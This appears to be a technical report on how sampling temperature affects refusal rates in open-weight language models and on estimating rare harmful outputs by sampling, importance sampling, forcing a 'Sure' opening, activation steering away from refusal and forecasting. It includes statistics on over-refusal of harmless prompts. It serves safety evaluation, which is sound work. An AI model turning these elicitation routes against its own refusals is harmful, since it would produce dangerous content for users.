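Temperatures above 1 make text more varied, which can help when writing fiction or generating several solutions to a problem. Howard and colleagues tested how these temperatures affect refusals in seven open-weight models, using 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, from XSTest and two other benchmarks. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten replies at each of three temperatures, with truncation settings chosen for that model. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

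At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled replies to these prompts were still coherent refusals. The remaining 8.1% were non-refusals or incoherent text. The next table shows the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal. The last column shows this share with refusal-gated decoding, which is described below.

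| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

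Even at a temperature of 1, ten samples included at least one non-refusal for 3% to 17% of the prompts that seemed safe under greedy decoding. If each sample at a temperature of 2 independently had an 8.1% chance of being a non-refusal, ten samples would include at least one for about 57% of these prompts, compared with the 14.5% to 38.2% in the table. Incoherent replies explain part of this difference. The rest suggests that non-refusals are concentrated on certain prompts.

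Counting any non-refusal among ten samples also gives the judge ten chances to make a mistake. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn about this problem in attacks that make many attempts. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for answers, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly report a non-refusal for 9.6% of prompts that the model always refuses.

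The judges that Howard and colleagues used made the opposite mistake, labeling some non-refusals as refusals in the human check described earlier. Some of the greedy "refusals" in the study may therefore have been answers or evasive replies. For those prompts, a sampled non-refusal does not mean that temperature weakened a refusal.

High temperature also changes how models word their refusals. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, refusals fell only from 95.6% of samples at temperature 1 to 92.5% at temperature 2, but the share of samples that matched a known refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. An evaluator who detected refusals by their openings would therefore report a drop of 25 percentage points instead of 3. Any refusal-token set or phrase list has to be built from replies sampled at the temperature under test.

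### A greedy check before sampling

Howard and colleagues developed refusal-gated decoding to keep a model's greedy refusals at high temperatures. The software starts each reply greedily and compares it with known refusal openings after every token. If the text no longer matches any opening, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature. Otherwise, it continues greedily and returns the refusal.

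The check raised the share of greedy refusals kept at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models answered greedily still went to ordinary sampling. The software discards the greedy text, so the replies to these prompts have the same distribution as without the check. The median time for such a request rose by 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas generating a full greedy reply first would nearly double it.

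The method works fairly well even when the list is incomplete. The list missed a fifth of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, but only 21% of the new replies sampled for those cases at a temperature of 2 were non-refusals.

However, the check preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones. On the Python question, greedy decoding leads to "I'm sorry, but I can't", so with the check the user would get a refusal every time instead of about 82% of the time. In the study, the check lowered the share of harmless prompts that models answered at a temperature of 2 by up to 8.1 percentage points. It also does nothing about harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

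This check, like the refusal-token threshold William_S proposed, keeps the decision to refuse from depending on random sampling. An evaluator can't predict the refusal rate of a system that uses either method from the first-token probabilities alone, because a prompt with a 55% chance of a refusal opening and one with a 99% chance may both be refused every time.

### When incoherent text looks safe

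At high temperatures, unlikely tokens can turn a reply into nonsense. Suppose "sorry" has a probability of 0.98 after "I'm" and 200 other tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally. At a temperature of 2 without truncation, the probability of "sorry" falls to 0.33. If ten tokens in a row had distributions like this, the chance of drawing the most likely token all ten times would be about 1 in 63,000, compared with 82% at a temperature of 1. A min-p of 0.1, applied after the temperature, would remove all 200 unlikely tokens.

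Real models can break down at high temperatures. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9, their software classified 70.5% of the replies as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97% at 2, so they switched to another truncation method. Nguyen and colleagues found that, without truncation, Mistral 7B's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 17.5% at a temperature of 1 to zero at 1.5. With min-p truncation, its accuracy at 1.5 was 18.4%.

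Nonsense contains no dangerous instructions, so a judge may label it as harmless or even as a refusal. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator samples 1,000 replies to harmful requests at each of two temperatures.

| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 900 | 300 |
| Harmful answer | 100 | 50 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 650 |

At the higher temperature, harmful answers fall from 10% to 5% of all replies but rise from 10% to 14% of coherent ones, so the overall drop doesn't show that the model became safer. The evaluator should report all three categories, because the overall rate describes what users receive and the rate among coherent replies shows what the model does when it writes readable text.

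Something similar may have happened in Larsen's study, where full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests the reason could be less coherent replies rather than stronger refusals. The study did not count incoherent replies separately, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

Software can detect much of this text. Howard and colleagues flagged replies that had very low probability under a small language model, repeated the same phrases, or contained too many characters outside the English alphabet. They counted these replies as neither refusals nor answers because judges label such text unreliably.

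The temperature at which text breaks down depends on the model and the truncation rule. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that some models lose less accuracy than others as the temperature rises, and that truncation did not improve these models at temperatures of 0.7 or 1. With the truncation method in *Min-k Sampling* (2026), replies at a temperature of 10 still beat greedy replies in 52.8% of comparisons. An evaluator who knows only that the temperature was 2 therefore knows little about how random the model's replies are.

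### Which settings to test

To learn what a product's users experience, an evaluator should use the product's own sampling settings. Beyer and colleagues argue for this in safety testing, where most researchers use greedy decoding. They point out that a model can look safe under greedy decoding and still produce harmful replies a significant fraction of the time when users sample from it. Some providers fix the temperature, so evaluators can't choose a different one.

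Greedy decoding tends to turn a strong preference into a certainty, which hides occasional harmful answers to requests that the model usually refuses. It can also make a model look worse, because on a harmless request like the Python question it hides the occasional helpful answer and exaggerates over-refusal. Gemma-4-E4B showed both effects in data from Howard and colleagues. With greedy decoding, it refused 85.0% of harmful prompts on one benchmark and answered 71.0% of harmless prompts on another. At a temperature of 2, it refused 78.6% and answered 76.6%.

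As with raw log-probabilities, the unmodified distribution (a temperature of 1 with no truncation or penalties) is the best choice for studying the model itself. But sampling from it may produce rare replies that a product's truncation would prevent.

Greedy decoding is still a useful test because it takes little compute and other people can largely repeat it. But if an evaluator has room for only two sets of results, those from the deployment settings and the unmodified distribution are usually more informative.

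### What to report

A refusal rate is much easier to interpret and reproduce if the evaluator reports the following:

- The exact model version, server software, number format, batch size, and type and number of GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size or hardware can significantly change greedy replies.
- The finished prompt, including the system prompt and chat template. When Beyer and colleagues removed the system message in one test of an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 47%.
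- The temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p and any penalties, with the order in which the software applies them. "Default settings" is not enough, because Qwen2.5's defaults include a top-p of 0.8, a top-k of 20 and a repetition penalty, while other models have different ones.
- Whether thinking was on, and the maximum length of a reply, which was 128 tokens for Howard and colleagues and 512 for Larsen.
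- The number of prompts, the number of replies per prompt, and the seeds.
- Whether the result is the share of replies that were refusals or the share of prompts with at least one non-refusal. The second figure tends to grow with the number of replies, so it means little without that number.
- The rules for labeling partial, hedged and incoherent replies, with a separate count of each.
- The judge's name, version, instructions and temperature, and how often it agreed with people on a sample of the replies. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defense. They found that two common judges could differ by as much as 24% depending on the model under test, so labels from a second judge are also worth reporting.

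## Estimating answers too rare to sample

A model may give a harmful answer so rarely that an evaluator who reads thousands of replies never sees one. Such answers still matter when many people use the model. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, it will write one such reply a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

### How many samples a rare answer takes

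If an answer has probability p, a single sampled reply misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent replies all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Probability of the answer | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
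| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, an evaluator who finds no harmful answer in 100 replies can rule out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured what checking only one reply can miss. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open-weight models and compared one greedy reply with 10,000 replies sampled at a temperature of 1.

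| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors add up over so many replies, but they probably can't explain the results for Llama and Qwen. Even if every harmful label for Olmo were wrong, the judge would have wrongly labeled only about one reply in 50,000 as harmful.

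### Starting from a rare opening

First-token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of replies an evaluator needs. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 replies. An evaluator forces that opening, samples 100 continuations, and finds that 80 are harmful. Replies that open with "Sure" then add 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008 to the total probability of a harmful reply. The sampling error comes only from the 0.80, which has a standard error of 0.04, so the relative standard error of the 0.0008 is 5%.

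For direct sampling, the relative standard error is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

When p is 0.0008, reaching 5% takes about 500,000 replies, or 5,000 times as many.

This comparison assumes that other openings rarely lead to harmful replies. Suppose 0.1% of the replies with other openings are harmful. These openings have a combined probability of 0.999, so they add 0.000999 and bring the true probability of a harmful reply to about 0.0018. The evaluator would report less than half of that, and the small standard error would make the estimate look precise.

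To check the assumption, the evaluator has to sample the other openings. If none of about 37,000 replies gives a harmful answer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that these openings add less than 0.00008, a tenth of the original estimate. That sample is far larger than 100 replies but less than a tenth of 500,000.

Any error in the probability of "Sure" also carries over to the result. Rounding its logit to the nearest 0.125 can change a small probability by about 6%, slightly more than the sampling error in this example. The estimate applies to only one set of sampling settings, since a higher temperature makes rare openings like "Sure" more common.

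### Measuring a token that never appears

An evaluator can estimate the probability that a reply contains a particular rare token without forcing any part of the reply. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) sample ordinary replies and add up the token's probability at each position, stopping if the token appears. The estimate is the average of these sums over many replies.

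For example, suppose a token has probabilities of 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.00001 at the three positions of a reply. That reply contributes their sum, 0.00008, to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it.

The researchers used this method on 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 120 million parameters. Some of the tokens they measured had a probability of about one in a billion, and the relative standard error for the rarest was 0.74%. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion replies to get that error down to even 10%. But the method can't measure how often a reply is harmful, because no single token decides that.

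### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the idea of a forced opening to whole replies. The evaluator samples from a proposal, a different distribution in which the rare answer is common, and then corrects for the difference. If p(y) is the probability of reply y under the model being tested and q(y) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ h(y) p(y) / q(y),

where the sum runs over N replies from the proposal, and h(y) is 1 for a reply that gives the answer of interest and 0 for any other.

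Forcing "Sure" means sampling from a proposal that always starts with "Sure", which gives every reply a weight p(y)/q(y) of 0.001. Importance sampling is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every reply being counted. Forcing a single opening violates this condition because it can't produce harmful replies that begin with other words.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tested importance sampling on models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton gave the models random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and estimated how often a particular token would be the most probable next token. The rare events therefore came from unusual inputs, not from random draws during a reply. The true probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model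 only 65,536 times.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling, favoring inputs that raised the target token's logit. One treated the input tokens as independent, and the other could find combinations of tokens that raised the logit together.

The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and calculated how often that distribution would make the target token the most probable. Quadratic Logit Decomposition split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion combinations. The other method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

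Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The method based on a normal distribution did worst, barely beating a method that gives every token the same estimate.

Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared three of the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate.

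Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each lead to a one-in-a-billion event. Their method was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition or tied with it when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but did worse when underestimates carried a much larger penalty. The best method therefore depends partly on which error would do more harm.

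### Importance sampling with an unsafe model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete replies from the five models in the table above. For each model, they built an unsafe version by shifting its activations away from refusal, and they adjusted how strongly to shift them and how soon to switch back to the original model. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

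The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful reply, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for much rarer answers. For example, the method estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and a chance of 0.0015 for a reworded version of the question. Direct sampling could check only the estimate for the reworded version.

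Yang and colleagues tested rarer events by using tokens whose probabilities they had already measured. They built each proposal distribution by training a copy of the model to produce the target token more often. For tokens with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in GPT-2 Small's outputs, about 1,100 samples put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while direct sampling would need about 92 million.

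Training each proposal took another 38,400 samples. Even so, the method needed over 800 times less computation than direct sampling. It needed at most about 11 times less when an output had to contain three particular tokens in any order.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead explores whole replies with a random walk. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their tokens, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

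An importance sampling estimate can look reliable and still be far too low. Suppose a model's harmful replies take two equally common forms, but the proposal produces the second form only once in 10,000 samples. About 95% of runs with 500 samples will miss the second form, and their estimates will be about half the true value.

Evaluators often check such estimates by calculating the effective sample size, which is high when the replies have similar weights. Yang and colleagues warn that this check can't detect missing replies. In the example, the effective sample size would be high because all the observed replies have similar weights.

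### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how risky the worst of 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the riskiest prompts in the test. If p is the probability that a prompt leads to the unwanted behavior, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

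ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.01. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.07, so the forecast p for the worst of 10,000 prompts is 0.046. Another division gives 2.05, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is 0.13.

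Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

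The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time and off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword for each substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this test may have been easier because the probabilities had to be high enough to measure by sampling.

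The method did worse in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which used first-token probabilities to measure risk. For real user prompts marked as toxic, the paper measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

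Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will be riskiest in deployment. The second assumption can fail by chance. If one prompt in 1,000 is of an especially risky kind, 37% of tests with 1,000 prompts will contain none, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about 100.

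### Extrapolating between two models

A forum post from 2026 describes another way to use a less safe version of a model. At each token, the software takes a weighted average of the original and less safe models' logits and samples from the result. The evaluator measures how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request, starting with mixtures that comply often and gradually giving the original model more weight. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as that weight increases, and the evaluator extends the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

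Suppose the compliance rate is 40% when the original model has a weight of 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of four at each step, so extending the line to a weight of 1 gives about 0.04%. If the rate instead fell by a factor of eight at each of the three steps from 0.7 to 1, the true figure would be about 0.005%, and we couldn't detect the difference from the three measurements.

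In a test on a small open-weight model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling. However, the test measured how well the method separated requests the model sometimes answers from those it almost never answers, not how accurately it estimated the probabilities. The method also requires a second model in which the behavior is common, and the straight line is only an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere. The method could also miss answers that the original model gives occasionally but the less safe version does not.

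### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumption | How an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | None about the tail | Not needed, but finding no cases gives only an upper limit |
| Forcing a rare opening | Other openings add little | Sample replies with other openings |
| Importance sampling | The proposal covers all the important replies | Compare estimates from different proposals |
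| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | The two parts of an activation are independent | Compare its estimates for more common tokens with direct counts |
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts | The line stays straight, and the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompts | Forecast the worst of a larger set of tested prompts from a small part of it |
| Extrapolating between models | The line stays straight up to the original model | Try it on requests where the original model complies often enough to measure |

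None of these checks can fully confirm that a method works for the rarest answers. A method that works for answers with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may still fail at 1 in a million, where direct sampling would need about 3 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Agreement between two proposals is also limited evidence, because both may miss the same replies.

The choice also depends on access to the model. Importance sampling requires the probability of each reply under both the original model and the proposal. If an API returns only text, an evaluator can still sample directly, or estimate the answer's probability for each prompt from repeated replies and then use the forecast across prompts.
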